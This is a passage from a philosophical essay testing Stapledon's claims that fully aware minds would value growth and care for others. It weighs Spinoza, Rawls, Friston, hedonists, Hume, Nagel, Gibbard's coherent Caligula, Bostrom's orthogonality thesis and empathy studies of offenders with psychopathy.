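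Spinoza's account of joy bears on growth because he defined joy as the passage from a lesser to a greater perfection, and sadness as the opposite. By perfection he meant power of acting. A body has more of this power if it can do more things and be affected by more things, and a mind has more of it if it can think more. On this account, a woman who learns to swim at sixty feels joy because she is gaining an ability. He also held that the mind strives, as far as it can, to imagine things that increase the body's power.

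But striving to persevere does not obviously require striving to grow. A limpet perseveres by holding on to its rock. Spinoza could argue that outside causes are always stronger in the end than any one person, so whoever wants to last needs all the power available, and growth would be a means to lasting. On another reading, persevering in one's being means acting out one's nature as fully as possible, and growth is part of that. This reading suits Stapledon better, but what it implies depends on the creature's nature. Spinoza remarked that a horse would be destroyed as much by turning into a man as by turning into an insect. If so, no creature strives for growth that would take it beyond its kind, however much wiser it might become.

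### Stapledon on fulfilment

Stapledon (1929), in *A Modern Theory of Ethics*, first considered F. H. Bradley's argument that every self is already committed to growing. Bradley (1846–1924), a British philosopher, held that the good is self-fulfilment. He pointed out that nobody would give up a pleasure today for a greater one tomorrow unless they cared about a self that lasts from one day to the next. People therefore want this lasting self to be fulfilled, and pleasure is only a sign that it is. But a narrow self can't be fulfilled because it is in conflict with itself. A selfish man, for example, needs his friends to do well but keeps sacrificing them to his own ends. Such conflicts end only when the self takes in more of the world, and ultimately all of it. Bradley concluded that anyone who wants anything at all "really" wills to become this larger self, whether he knows it or not.

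If this argument worked, it would prove that all selves want to grow. Stapledon thought it confused what a person wills with what would have to happen for him to get it. Someone who wants to be an artist may need years of training that he has never imagined, but that doesn't mean he wills the training. Otherwise we would have to say that anyone who has ever liked boating wills to be a sailor. According to Stapledon, the only thing every self wills is to experience the fulfilment of the needs it feels, and perhaps some selves could never be fulfilled. A will of this kind gives no reason to acquire new needs, and having very few would often make it easier to satisfy.

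Stapledon also thought that Bradley was wrong about the role of the self. In his view, a scientist who did research merely to enlarge his own mind would lack the scientific spirit, since a real scientist feels that the world ought to be understood. This counts against any claim that developed minds value their own growth for its own sake. An astronomer may grow for forty years while caring only about stars, and if you asked her what she valued, she might never mention her development. Stapledon could reply that she values the activity through which she grows. But she would then value it as the study of stars rather than as growth, and might be content to stop growing once there was nothing left to learn about them.

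Stapledon's own theory starts from tendencies, which are what a thing would do if nothing prevented it. He identified some tendencies as teleological, or directed to an end, because they adapt to circumstances to reach the same result. For example, a bird whose half-built nest blows away goes back for more straw. He called an unfulfilled teleological tendency a need, and held that "good" means the fulfilment of such tendencies, whether or not anybody is conscious of it. On this view, the free development of a plant is good even if the plant feels nothing.

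Stapledon imagined a man who looks back on a life of unusual breadth and intensity and says he has always longed to be as passive as a stone. The example was meant to show how little consciousness had to do with what makes a life good. On Stapledon's theory, the man's life was good despite his wishes because it fulfilled his nature. This supports the value of growth but concedes that some who grow may not value it, which counts against the confident claims of the 1948 lecture.

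Stapledon's theory covers all living things. He allowed that it might extend further, because if biologists could explain directed behaviour completely by physical laws, the fulfilment of any activity would be good to some degree, presumably including a stone's fall. He made a narrower claim about minds, that creatures capable of mental activity need it for its own sake, just as they need to exercise their muscles. He listed impulses to know, to create, to have emotional experiences and to do things that take skill. His claim is plausible for children and ravens, but exercise is different from growth. For example, a retired pianist who plays the same twelve pieces every evening exercises her mind but isn't necessarily developing it.

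Different kinds of creature also have different tendencies. In its normal development, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a surface to settle on, then attaches itself and reabsorbs much of the nervous system it used for swimming. By Stapledon's standard, the settled adult is the larva's fulfilment, and if the larva were conscious, its nature would lead it away from personal growth. Fulfilment under this theory depends on what each kind of creature tends towards, which may not be a larger mind.

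### Rawls on chess and draughts

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) proposed what he called the Aristotelian Principle: other things being equal, human beings enjoy exercising their abilities, and they enjoy it more as they develop an ability further or as it becomes more complex. Someone who plays both chess and draughts well will generally prefer chess. Rawls suggested that complex activities are more enjoyable because they offer more variety and more room for ingenuity. He added that seeing other people exercise well-trained abilities makes us want to do the same.

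Rawls offered this as a general tendency that other things can outweigh. Learning becomes harder as one goes on, so most people stop at the point where the extra strain costs more than the extra enjoyment is worth. He thought that everyday life and the behaviour of children bore the principle out, that some of the higher animals showed it too, and that evolution might explain it. It is an empirical claim, so an alien species with a different history might enjoy its simplest abilities the most. (Whether the principle fits all human societies equally well is a further question, since some critics regard growth as the ideal of a particular culture.)

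Rawls also described an exception. An intelligent man with unusual mathematical skill supports himself by solving hard problems for a fee, but the only thing he enjoys is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls said that we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that made him avoid people. But if the man would choose to count grass after full reflection, then it is good for him. Stapledon's exception for perversion would apply here, but Rawls was prepared to find no perversion and accept the result.

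These arguments apply to fewer beings the more directly they concern growth. Spinoza holds that everything strives to persevere, but a thing can persevere by staying as it is. Rawls's principle does describe a motive to develop, but it applies only to human beings and perhaps a few animals, and it holds only for the most part. Stapledon attributes his tendencies to all organisms, but they lead to growth only in those whose nature is to grow.

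### The contented recluse

The recluse under the ice is content and has no wish to develop. Spinoza would say that it still strives to persevere, but that it feels no joy while nothing changes, because he defines joy as a passage to greater perfection. He noted that a man born with the perfection to which others pass would have it without feeling joy. In the last part of the *Ethics*, he describes the highest human state, blessedness, as having perfection rather than passing to it. He would not have called a being in that state stunted for having no further to go, so his main objection to the recluse would be that it understands so little.

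Stapledon would say that if the recluse's mind could take in far more than warmth and food, its life is less good than it might have been, however it feels about that life. He thought the same of a child whose mental growth stops early. But we know what the child is missing because members of its species usually grow up. The recluse hatched alone, so nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was an adult of a simple kind or a stunted member of a complicated one. Even if its capacities are large, it may have no drive to use them. Stapledon himself distinguished capacity from tendency when he wrote that stones have the capacity to choke people but no tendency to do so.

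None of the three arguments, then, shows that the recluse is impossible. At most, Stapledon's shows that it may be missing something.

### A schoolmaster who grows in cruelty

Suppose a schoolmaster enjoys humiliating boys and gets better at it every year. He begins by shouting. After ten years he can tell from the way a boy holds his pen which remark will make him cry, and after twenty he can do it with a compliment. He has learned to perceive other people more finely and accurately, and to act more inventively. Rawls's principle would lead us to expect him to enjoy the compliment more than the shouting. Rawls would add that the man wrongs the boys, but that judgment comes from his theory of justice, and the drive to exercise complex abilities applies to cruelty as much as to chess.

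Spinoza thought that such pleasures were always mixed with sadness. He held that hatred is itself a kind of sadness, and that anyone who enjoys the suffering of a being he hates also feels some sadness because he imagines something like himself in pain. If he is right, cruelty always reduces the cruel person's power. A schoolmaster who feels no hatred and treats cruelty as a sport is harder for Spinoza's account to explain.

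Stapledon objected to Bradley that if growth consisted in developing the desires one has, it would include developing the desire to take pleasure in the suffering of others. He thought that desire ought to be resisted and destroyed, and he allowed that the ruling impulses of some whole personalities might be opposed to the good. But he also held that every fulfilment of a tendency, considered in isolation, is intrinsically good. On this view, the schoolmaster's success is a small good that happens to destroy much greater ones, namely the needs of the boys. Many people would say there is nothing good about it, even apart from the harm it does.

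A drive to develop can therefore expand a mind without improving it. Stapledon's later definition of growth requires appropriate feeling as well as awareness. This excludes the schoolmaster, who could have a strong drive to become more aware but none to feel appropriately.

### Would intelligence decay in luxury?

In the 1948 lecture, Stapledon gave another reason for thinking that a mind should keep developing. In his push-button utopia, machines do all the work and supply every entertainment, and fresh interests or suitable drugs cure any boredom. He argued that human beings had risen by intelligence and versatility, and that a species perfectly adapted to unchanging surroundings would gradually lose both. It might survive for millions of years, but sooner or later something new would threaten it, and it would no longer have the intelligence to respond.

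Intelligence might slowly decline if clever people had no more surviving children than anyone else. Animals do not pass on the effects of disuse to their young, but natural selection stops maintaining an organ that no longer affects survival or reproduction. Some fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations, for example, have lost their eyes. Habits of thought could disappear much faster, within a generation or two.

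However, this argument for growth shows only that people need intelligence in case of emergencies. A person who cared only about pleasure could accept it, since the catastrophe would end the pleasure too. If the engineers added a machine that detected and dealt with every possible threat until the sun burned out, the argument would no longer count against the utopia. Stapledon plainly would still have objected, because he said that survival value is not the test in matters of the spirit, and he called such a life degraded as well as dangerous. The threat from outside strengthens his case with people who don't already share his values, but his own objection doesn't depend on it.

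His 1929 theory supplies a better objection to the utopia, at least for the first generation. The people who first move in have capacities for thought, love and skilled work that they leave unused, so their lives are unfulfilled however much they enjoy the entertainments. But after a million years of decay, their descendants no longer have those capacities. What remains of their nature may be perfectly suited to pressing buttons. If so, they are as fulfilled as any creature can be, and the theory gives no grounds for objecting to their lives.

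Condemning the last generation as well requires the claim that fulfilling a more complex nature is better than fulfilling a simple one. Stapledon thought that a more complex being attains a more complex fulfilment, and he was inclined to call this a greater fulfilment. But he admitted that it was unclear how to compare the fulfilments of different tendencies. The inhabitants of the utopia would dispute that a more complex fulfilment is worth more, if any of them could still understand the argument. People who still object after the engineers have installed the last machine do seem to value growth for its own sake, but they have already grown, so their objection may not show that other beings would value it too.

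### The dark room

Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, seems to imply that minds would avoid anything new. According to the principle, living things that keep themselves going act to minimise "surprise", a technical term. The surprise of a sensory state *s* is −ln *p*(*s* | *m*), where *p*(*s* | *m*) is the probability of *s* under the animal's model of the world, *m*. A state with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 6.9. The obvious objection is that animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there until they die, even though doing so could keep their surprise very low.

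In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), written as a conversation with the computer scientist Chris Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark, Friston replied that surprise depends on the model, and that an animal's body and brain already embody expectations about how it lives. A mouse's model makes it highly probable that the mouse will be warm and fed. A starving mouse in a dark room is therefore in a state that its model makes very improbable, even though nothing in the room changes, so it can reduce its surprise by going out to look for food.

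This explains why a hungry mouse leaves the room. If the room had a heater and an endless supply of grain, we could explain the mouse's leaving only by supposing that its model includes an expectation of exploring. Some species may well have that expectation, though barnacles presumably do not. The theory can accommodate both, so minimising surprise neither forbids curiosity nor requires it. The theory also risks explaining too much, because we can account for any behaviour by adding that the animal expected to behave that way. The explanation is informative only if there is independent evidence of the expectation, such as signs of distress in a mouse that has everything except somewhere to explore.

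Later versions of the theory account for curiosity better. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value* (2015), Friston, Francesco Rigoli and colleagues proposed that agents choose between courses of action partly by how much information each is likely to provide. An agent that doesn't know what is behind a door therefore has a reason to open it, even when it isn't hungry. This reason weakens as the agent learns, and disappears once it knows the building thoroughly and expects to find nothing new. A mind of this kind would stop growing once its picture of its world was good enough, which might not take long in a small world such as a patch of sea under the ice.

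### If pleasure is what experience shows to be good

Hedonists offer a different account of what every mind would value. In *The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu argues that people disagree so widely about morality because most ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable and lead many people to error. He makes an exception for attending to our own experience. Just as we can look at a lemon and notice that our experience of yellow is bright, we can feel pleasure and notice that the experience is good. Sharon Rawlette similarly holds in *The Feeling of Value* (2016) that goodness and badness are part of how some experiences feel, and that we get our idea of value from these felt qualities.

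If hedonists are right, growth is good only when it leads to pleasure. The luxury utopia would be an excellent place to live once the engineers had dealt with the threats. A Vulcan that made great discoveries would have nothing good in its own life, though its discoveries might please others. A fully developed mind that looked honestly at its experience would conclude that its development had been worthwhile because of what it came to feel.

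Like Stapledon's claim, the hedonist's is universal and relies on what experience shows directly. But the hedonist can find witnesses more easily. Stapledon needed the judgment of awakened minds and had trouble saying who they were, while the hedonist can ask anyone who has enjoyed a hot bath, including the recluse.

In 1929, Stapledon argued against hedonism on the ground that pleasure comes from striving. We feel pleased when something we are trying to do succeeds and displeased when something thwarts it, so we must be striving for something before we can take pleasure in getting it. Following the psychologist William McDougall, he noted that even sweetness is pleasant only while we still tend to eat sweet things. The tenth chocolate tastes as sweet as the first but is less pleasant. On this view, pleasure is a sign that a tendency is being fulfilled, and hedonists mistake that sign for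 the fulfilment itself.

The argument has two problems. First, if wanting and liking are separate systems, as the neuroscientists Chalmers cites believe, then people can like things they were not striving for, such as the smell of bread from an open window. Second, even if all pleasure did come from striving, the pleasure could still be the only good part of the process.

The hedonists' argument is more vulnerable at two other points. First, introspection clearly shows that pleasure feels a certain way and that we usually want it to continue, but it is less clear that it shows pleasure is *good* in the sense that somebody else's pleasure might be good. Second, if experience can reveal that one thing is good, it might reveal that others are too. Someone who finally understands a proof may report that the understanding itself seemed worth having, and not just the pleasure that came with it.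 Sinhababu has to say either that she has misdescribed the pleasure or that her judgement came from one of the unreliable sources, but she might reply that she attended to her experience as carefully as he did to his.

The dispute makes less practical difference for human beings than one might expect. If Rawls is right that people enjoy their abilities more as they develop them, a hedonist has good reason to recommend learning chess, and to regret a society in which nobody develops such skills. The same recommendation would hold for any other species that enjoys its abilities in this way. It would not apply to the recluse if warm water gives it as much pleasure as chess gives a grandmaster.

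## Does awareness of another's needs lead to caring about them?

The fourth premise of Stapledon's argument is that unprejudiced awareness of a need leads a mind to espouse it. Most people who see a child fall off a bicycle do want to help before they have thought about it. But a landlord may know exactly how little his tenants have left after paying rent and raise it anyway. Perhaps he has never grasped what it is like to be unable to afford heating in winter. If he does grasp it and still doesn't care, the premise is false.

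### Hume on what moves people to act

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought reasoning could only compare ideas or discover causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the total would not move him to act without that desire. Knowing that the ice is thin keeps a skater off the pond only because she doesn't want to drown. Hume also argued that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent the world, so it cannot be false and nothing we learn can contradict it. He concluded that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not reasoning badly.

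Later followers of Hume distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when a state of mind and the world don't match. If I believe there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, I should change my belief, but if I want milk in the fridge and there isn't any, I should go and buy some. On this view, John's knowledge that Jane needs a room to paint in is a belief, and however accurate he makes it, it need not become a wish that she had one.

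Hume held that people have a tendency he called sympathy, through which a lively idea of someone else's feeling turns into the feeling itself. To show that people are not indifferent to one another, he asked in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) whether anyone out walking would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. But he treated sympathy as a fact about how human beings are made, so a creature made differently could know that stepping on gouty toes hurts and not care. Hume could therefore agree with Stapledon about nearly everyone in the lecture audience but disagree with him about beings in other galaxies.

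### Nagel's argument for altruism

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that this account gets the order of events wrong. He granted that anyone who does something on purpose wants, in some sense, to do it. But while some desires, such as thirst, simply come over us, we form others because we see a reason to. For example, a woman who isn't hungry buys bread on Saturday because the shop will be shut on Sunday. She wants to go to the shop because she has seen that she will need bread. Although a desire is always present when someone acts, this doesn't show that the desire had to come first.

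Nagel began with prudence. If a man is going to need Italian in six weeks, he has a reason to start learning it today, even if the lessons would satisfy none of his present desires. To deny this, he would have to treat the present as the only real time. Nagel thought that someone who counts only his own needs as reasons makes a parallel mistake about people. He reasons as if others were less real than he is, though he may say otherwise. Nagel called this practical solipsism, after the theory that only one's own mind exists.

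Nagel distinguished subjective reasons from objective ones. He defined a reason as a feature *R* such that, for every person *p* and every event *A*, if *A* has *R*, then *p* has some reason to promote *A*. The reason is subjective if the description of *R* refers to *p*, and objective if it does not. If *R* is "relieves *p*'s pain", each person has a reason to relieve their own pain but not anyone else's. If *R* is "relieves someone's pain", everyone has a reason to relieve anyone's pain. Nagel argued that subjective reasons are acceptable only when objective ones support them.

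A hypothetical case shows why Nagel thought so. A man in hospital, muddled by fever, reads a chart saying that the patient in bed four is in severe pain and that morphine would stop it. He counts only his own needs as reasons, so he sees no reason to want the patient to have it. Then he notices that he is in bed four. He has learned nothing else about the pain, the drug or the patient. If this gives him a reason where he saw none before, Nagel would say he has been unable to think of himself as just one of the people on the ward.

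Stapledon held that a mind encounters itself as one object among others, but he did not explain why this should make it take up the others' needs. Nagel offered an explanation, and he also held that accepting a reason for something includes being disposed to want it or do it. If his argument works, a mind that saw itself as one among many would care about the others unless something interfered.

### Where each side can resist

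The man in the hospital can resist the argument when he reads the chart. He agrees that the patient is real, is in pain and has an excellent reason to want morphine. He even accepts that everyone has reason to relieve their own pain. But he denies that another person's reason gives him one. A chess player can see that her opponent has every reason to take her queen without wanting it to happen. When the man discovers that he is in bed four, he may say that learning this kind of fact about oneself often changes what one should do. A traveller on a platform who realises that the departing train is hers is right to run, even though she has learned nothing else about the train.

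He can also reject the comparison with prudence. The man who studies Italian will later use it himself, whereas the next patient is a different person. A follower of Hume can accept that Nagel's argument changes people's behaviour but explain the change by a desire they already had, such as a wish to be consistent or a dislike of thinking themselves special.

Defenders of Nagel can reply to defenders of Hume with the case of a man who knows his tooth will be agonizing on Friday but doesn't call the dentist, because nothing he wants today depends on it. If he is making a mistake, then some knowledge should move us regardless of what we want, and existing desires are not the only source of reasons. Anyone who denies that he is making a mistake has to treat ordinary prudence as merely a taste that most people share. Some philosophers do, but that view is hard to accept.

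Nagel also appealed to resentment. If you resent someone for standing on your foot, you think your pain gives him a reason to move. Someone who believes that people have reasons to relieve only their own pain can't think this, so he would have to give up resentment and feel only annoyance. Most selfish people couldn't do that. But a being that had never felt resentment would have nothing to give up, and the claim about all conscious beings includes beings like that.

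In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel allowed that some reasons belong only to the person who has them. A man who badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to do so, but other people needn't care whether he reaches the top. Nagel still thought pain is bad whoever feels it. This would leave Stapledon with a narrower premise than he wanted. He said that espousal is appropriate to any need considered by itself, which would include Jane's need to paint as well as a stranger's need for morphine.

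The argument makes selfishness look arbitrary, which gives anyone who dislikes being arbitrary a reason to take it seriously, but it does not show that a selfish person contradicts himself. A mind can "see others as fully real", in the sense of knowing that they exist, feel and have reasons of their own, and remain unmoved. If the phrase also means counting their reasons as one's own, the premise is true, but only because the definition already includes caring.

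### A Caligula who makes no mistakes

The landlord doesn't care about his tenants' suffering. A harder case for Stapledon is someone who understands suffering and wants more of it. In *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999), the American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who reasons perfectly, has no false beliefs, and aims to make other people suffer as much as possible.

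A cruel ruler could understand other people's needs and use that knowledge to hurt them. He would be calm and sleep well. He would pay doctors to keep his victims healthy so that they could go on suffering, and he would know which of his guards was afraid of drowning. If Jane lived in his city, he would notice before John did that she needed a room, and he would make sure she never found one. He could predict what people would feel and detect needs they had never mentioned, so he would count as one of the most aware people in Rome by any test of awareness that left out his aims.

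This case is more awkward for Stapledon because he said in the lecture that awareness of oneself and others had made human beings capable of "all the forms of developed loving and hating". Some hatred needs as much insight into another person as love does. A man who has held a grudge against his former business partner for thirty years wants the partner to be ruined and to know who ruined him, which makes sense only if he sees the partner as having a mind. If the same awareness makes both love and hatred possible, something else must determine which of them a person feels.

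The American philosopher Sharon Street called beings like Caligula "ideally coherent eccentrics" in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argued that they are possible, and that if they really were coherent, they would have reason to act on their strange values. She thought we find this hard to accept partly because we picture a human being with one peculiar wish, who would have many other wishes that conflicted with it. We have to picture a creature very unlike us to imagine the case properly.

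Her title refers to a man invented by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a mild one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as anyone would. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Street's point that, if his preferences change at midnight like this, the man on Monday and the man on Tuesday are effectively at war, with one plotting to make the other suffer. (If he did not mind on Tuesdays either, it would be unclear whether he was in agony at all.)

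This man is a problem for Nagel, as Caligula is, because Nagel's argument for altruism starts from prudence. If someone can ignore all his future Tuesdays without making any mistake, then seeing all the days of one's life as equally real does not make one care about each of them. It would then be surprising if seeing other people as equally real made one care about them.

### Is Caligula confused, or impossible?

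Some philosophers answer that Caligula is confused because his aim conflicts with what he must accept in order to act. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard made this kind of argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She held that people step back from their impulses and ask whether they are reasons to act. Someone who treats his own aims as worth pursuing because he has chosen them must value his capacity to choose, and so must value the same capacity in everyone else. Gibbard devised his Caligula in reply to this argument. Caligula can say that he values his own choosing, not choosing in general. Like the man in the hospital, he declines to generalize from his own case, and it is hard to find a contradiction in that.

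Korsgaard's argument is a form of constitutivism, which derives rules for everybody from what it takes to be an agent, a being that acts for reasons. If such a rule exists, Caligula cannot escape it by having unusual aims. Walden, in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, describes grounding moral requirements in agency as the theory's highest ambition. But the more closely the theory ties morality to acting, the harder it is to explain how people act badly. If obeying the moral law is part of being an agent, a murderer would seem not to be acting at all. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, tries to solve this problem by distinguishing rules that make an activity what it is, such as how a bishop moves in chess, from rules that regulate it, such as not distracting an opponent. On this view, an agent can violate the moral law and still be an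 agent, just as a player who hums to distract her opponent is still playing chess.

This solution makes constitutivism more believable but less useful to Stapledon. If Caligula is an agent who violates a rule that binds him, then he *ought* to care about others, but he doesn't, and nothing about being an agent will make him care. Stapledon claimed that awakened beings would accept the ideal. To defend that claim, he would have to show that a fully aware Caligula could not exist, not just that Caligula is wrong.

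One argument holds that Caligula could not fully understand other people's pain and still want them to suffer. A person who has never felt pain can learn that it makes people scream, but not what it is like. Someone who has felt it understands another's pain by imagining it, and vivid imagining hurts a little, so the argument concludes that full understanding brings aversion. Caligula may accept the premises but reject the conclusion. He dislikes feeling pain, even in imagination, but it does not follow that he dislikes other people feeling it. He may want them to feel it precisely because he knows how dreadful it is. Similarly, a nurse may feel a twinge each time she gives a painful injection and still give it.

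A more modest argument is that nobody could become Caligula. A child learns what others feel largely from people who care for him, and a child who delighted in hurting them would soon have few people left to learn from. This may well be true of human beings. Stapledon compared his ideal to the law of gravity, which describes how real things behave, so he could perhaps accept that a Caligula is conceivable if one could never come about. Extending the argument to other species would take evidence, and there is none yet.

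### Intelligence and awareness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a general claim of this kind, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper about advanced artificial minds. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a superb planner might have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis, but Bostrom noted that the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

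The thesis does not strictly contradict Stapledon. An intelligent machine might predict what people will do when they are hurt without having any experiences itself, but Stapledon was talking about beings that have feelings and know others as subjects. A defender of his could say that such beings learn that pain is bad, which no skill at prediction could teach them. Rawlette's view that badness is part of how pain feels fits this reply well. If the reply is right, consciousness limits a mind's goals in a way that intelligence does not.

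But having had a toothache leads me to care about yours only if I also take the step that the man reading the chart refuses to take. Bostrom's point about overriding desires also applies to conscious beings. Perhaps full awareness of someone's pain always produces a little concern, even in Caligula, but his love of cruelty outweighs it every time. Stapledon's premise would then be true, but his conclusion would still be wrong, because he said that awakened beings accept the ideal as their supreme end, and Caligula's slight concern falls short of that.

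### Offenders with psychopathy, with and without instructions

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose typical features include egocentricity, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. It affects about one per cent of the population and about ten per cent of male prisoners, according to the University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013). People with psychopathy are far less lucid than Gibbard's hypothetical Caligula, but some seem to understand other people well enough to charm and cheat them.

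In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues published a brain-imaging study in the journal *Brain* that compared 18 offenders diagnosed with psychopathy, all from secure institutions, with a comparison group. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* explains that the participants first watched short films in which one hand touched another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers asked them to watch as they would a favourite film, then showed the films again and told them to try to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to identify the brain regions that respond to being touched, so that they could see how far the same regions responded to watching someone else being touched.

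When they simply watched, the offenders showed less activity than the comparison group in brain regions involved in movement, touch and emotion. When they tried to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. The researchers concluded that people with psychopathy can share others' feelings but do so less automatically. Two of the researchers, Keysers and Gazzola, later generalised the result in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, which distinguishes the ability to empathise from the propensity to do so. It suggests that the propensity may better predict whether someone will make sacrifices to help others.

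A smaller effect of the same kind appeared in people who were not prisoners. *Reduced Multivoxel Pattern Similarity of Vicarious Neural Pain Responses in Psychopathy* describes 21 volunteers who received painful pressure and watched a live video of a stranger receiving it. In volunteers with more psychopathic traits, the patterns of activity in one brain region, the left anterior insula, were less similar between the two situations. After the researchers asked the volunteers to empathise, this relation no longer appeared.

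Another study found that instructions to imagine someone else's injury did not restore a normal response in men with psychopathy. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of hands and feet in everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. The 37 men with the highest psychopathy scores responded typically when they imagined the accident happening to themselves, but not when they imagined it happening to someone else. The stronger a man's callousness and related traits, the less his amygdala and insula, which usually respond to pain and threat, reacted when he imagined someone else's injury. The researchers had matched the groups for IQ, so lower intelligence does not explain this.

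The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Meffert's team asked people to feel what the person in the film felt, whereas Decety's team asked them to imagine the accident happening to someone else, which a man can do without feeling much. The materials also differed, since Meffert's films of one hand stroking or hurting another show a relationship that is missing from a picture of a toe under a heavy object.

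None of these scans measured concern. We can understand what another person feels, share the feeling and want the person to be better off, and each can occur without the others. The films mainly tested sharing, and only through brain activity, which is why the review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the researchers' interpretation somewhat speculative. Nobody in the scanner had a chance to help anyone, and a prisoner could share the pain of a slap when instructed to without becoming any kinder in his intentions.

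Other evidence separates understanding from concern more directly. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that people with strong psychopathic traits take another person's perspective about as well as others do when told to, but less well when nothing prompts them. It also reports signs that they may recognise moral matters without acting accordingly. PsyPost's *Researchers map the specific empathy blind spots* describes a questionnaire study in which egocentric people had less desire to care for others, although they could still understand and even mirror others' feelings fairly well. Callous people had a wider deficit, which included sharing others' feelings less.

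A defender of Stapledon could also cite the Dutch study. On this reading, the offenders pay little attention to other people's feelings unless told to, so much of the time they are not really aware of those feelings, but they respond normally when they do attend to them. Their lack of concern would then come from lack of awareness, as the premise implies. To test this, a researcher could instruct the offenders to empathise with someone, then give them a chance to help at some sacrifice to themselves, and see whether they helped as often as other people did. If they shared the person's feelings but helped less often, this defence would fail.

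Even if people helped once they saw another's need, we would still have to explain why they hadn't looked before. People notice what matters to them. A mother may sleep through the noise of the dustmen but wake when her baby cries behind two closed doors. If caring about others is part of what makes us aware of them, a mind without concern might never become aware enough of others' needs to start caring.

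### The exception for perversion

Stapledon could exclude both Caligula and the offenders from his claim by calling them perverted. General claims can have exceptions. For example, a man born with one kidney does not disprove the claim that human beings have two. But a scan can show that he has only one kidney. Stapledon would also need a way to recognise perversion other than by a rejection of the ideal, or his exception would protect his claim from every counterexample.

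Stapledon's own definition of perversion does not show that Caligula is perverted. For that, we would have to know that his need to see suffering is a minor one. Stapledon ranks it as minor because a properly developed mind would not have it, but he was trying to establish that every developed mind would reject it. By this reasoning, any being who rejects the ideal would count as obsessed with something minor.

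Stapledon thought that everyone is perverted to some degree, so if perversion disqualified a witness, there would be no witnesses left. He would do better to claim that the freer a mind is from obsession, the more fully it accepts the ideal. Evidence could support or undermine this claim if people could measure obsession without asking about the ideal.

The 1949 article contains the beginnings of such a measure. In it, Stapledon said that obsession with one part of the world may permanently blind a mind to the rest. An obsessed person should therefore misjudge or overlook matters outside the obsession, in ways that others can check. A gambler who can recite last year's racing results but doesn't know which school his daughter attends shows one sign of obsession. Obsession also tends to continue even when it defeats the person's other purposes, and the person often tries to stop and can't.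 It usually follows something in the person's past, perhaps a fright or a long period of want, and it may weaken if circumstances improve.

Assessors could look for these signs in records of people's lives with every mention of company and solitude removed, and decide how obsessed each person was before learning who valued community. If the people who did not value it were no more obsessed than the rest, Stapledon could not defend his claim by calling them perverted. The assessors would also have to judge his supporters by the same standard. For example, the founder of a great charity may not have noticed for ten years that her own children are miserable. If the assessors exclude the testimony of a hermit who forgets to eat as perverted, they should exclude hers too, even though it supports Stapledon.

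Offenders with psychopathy would not fit the exception well. They may notice less than other people do, but the studies suggest that they tend not to pay much attention to others, not that they are obsessed with some minor need. Stapledon could say instead that they are not aware enough of others for his claim to cover them. He would then have to decide whether awareness means being able to notice others' feelings or usually noticing them. If the ability is enough, the Dutch results suggest that some of these men have it and are still callous. If awareness requires a habit of attending to others, these men are not counterexamples, but that habit is already a large part of caring.

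A human Caligula would probably fail the test. He would have grown up needing affection like anyone, and the assessors would expect to find that he still needed it after thirty years of cruelty, and that there were things he had stopped letting himself notice. A creature from a species that had never needed affection might show no such signs. If it was fully aware, felt no regret and still enjoyed others' suffering, Stapledon would have to count it as an awakened mind that rejected his ideal.

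## Does being a person require other persons?

A fully aware Caligula would refute Stapledon's premise that unprejudiced awareness of a need leads a mind to adopt it. But Stapledon also held that personality involves community, which might support his conclusion without appealing to sympathy. If nobody could be a person without other persons, anyone who wanted to remain a person would seem to have a reason to want company. Stapledon described an infant waking to "I", "you" and "we" together, but he offered no argument that it could not wake to "I" alone, though other philosophers have tried to supply one.

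The claim that persons need other persons can mean several things. A being might need others to become a person, as a child needs somebody to teach it to talk. It might need them to remain a person, so that someone alone on a desert island for enough years would stop being a person while still alive. Or a person might have to value others for their own sake. Only this last claim supports Stapledon's view, and people often argue for one of the first two and then assume the third.

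Persons might need one another causally, as a tomato plant needs water because of how plants work. Or the need might be conceptual, as a man needs a niece or nephew to be an uncle because of what an uncle is. A purely causal need may be limited to human beings, but a conceptual need would apply to any person anywhere.

### Hegel on recognition

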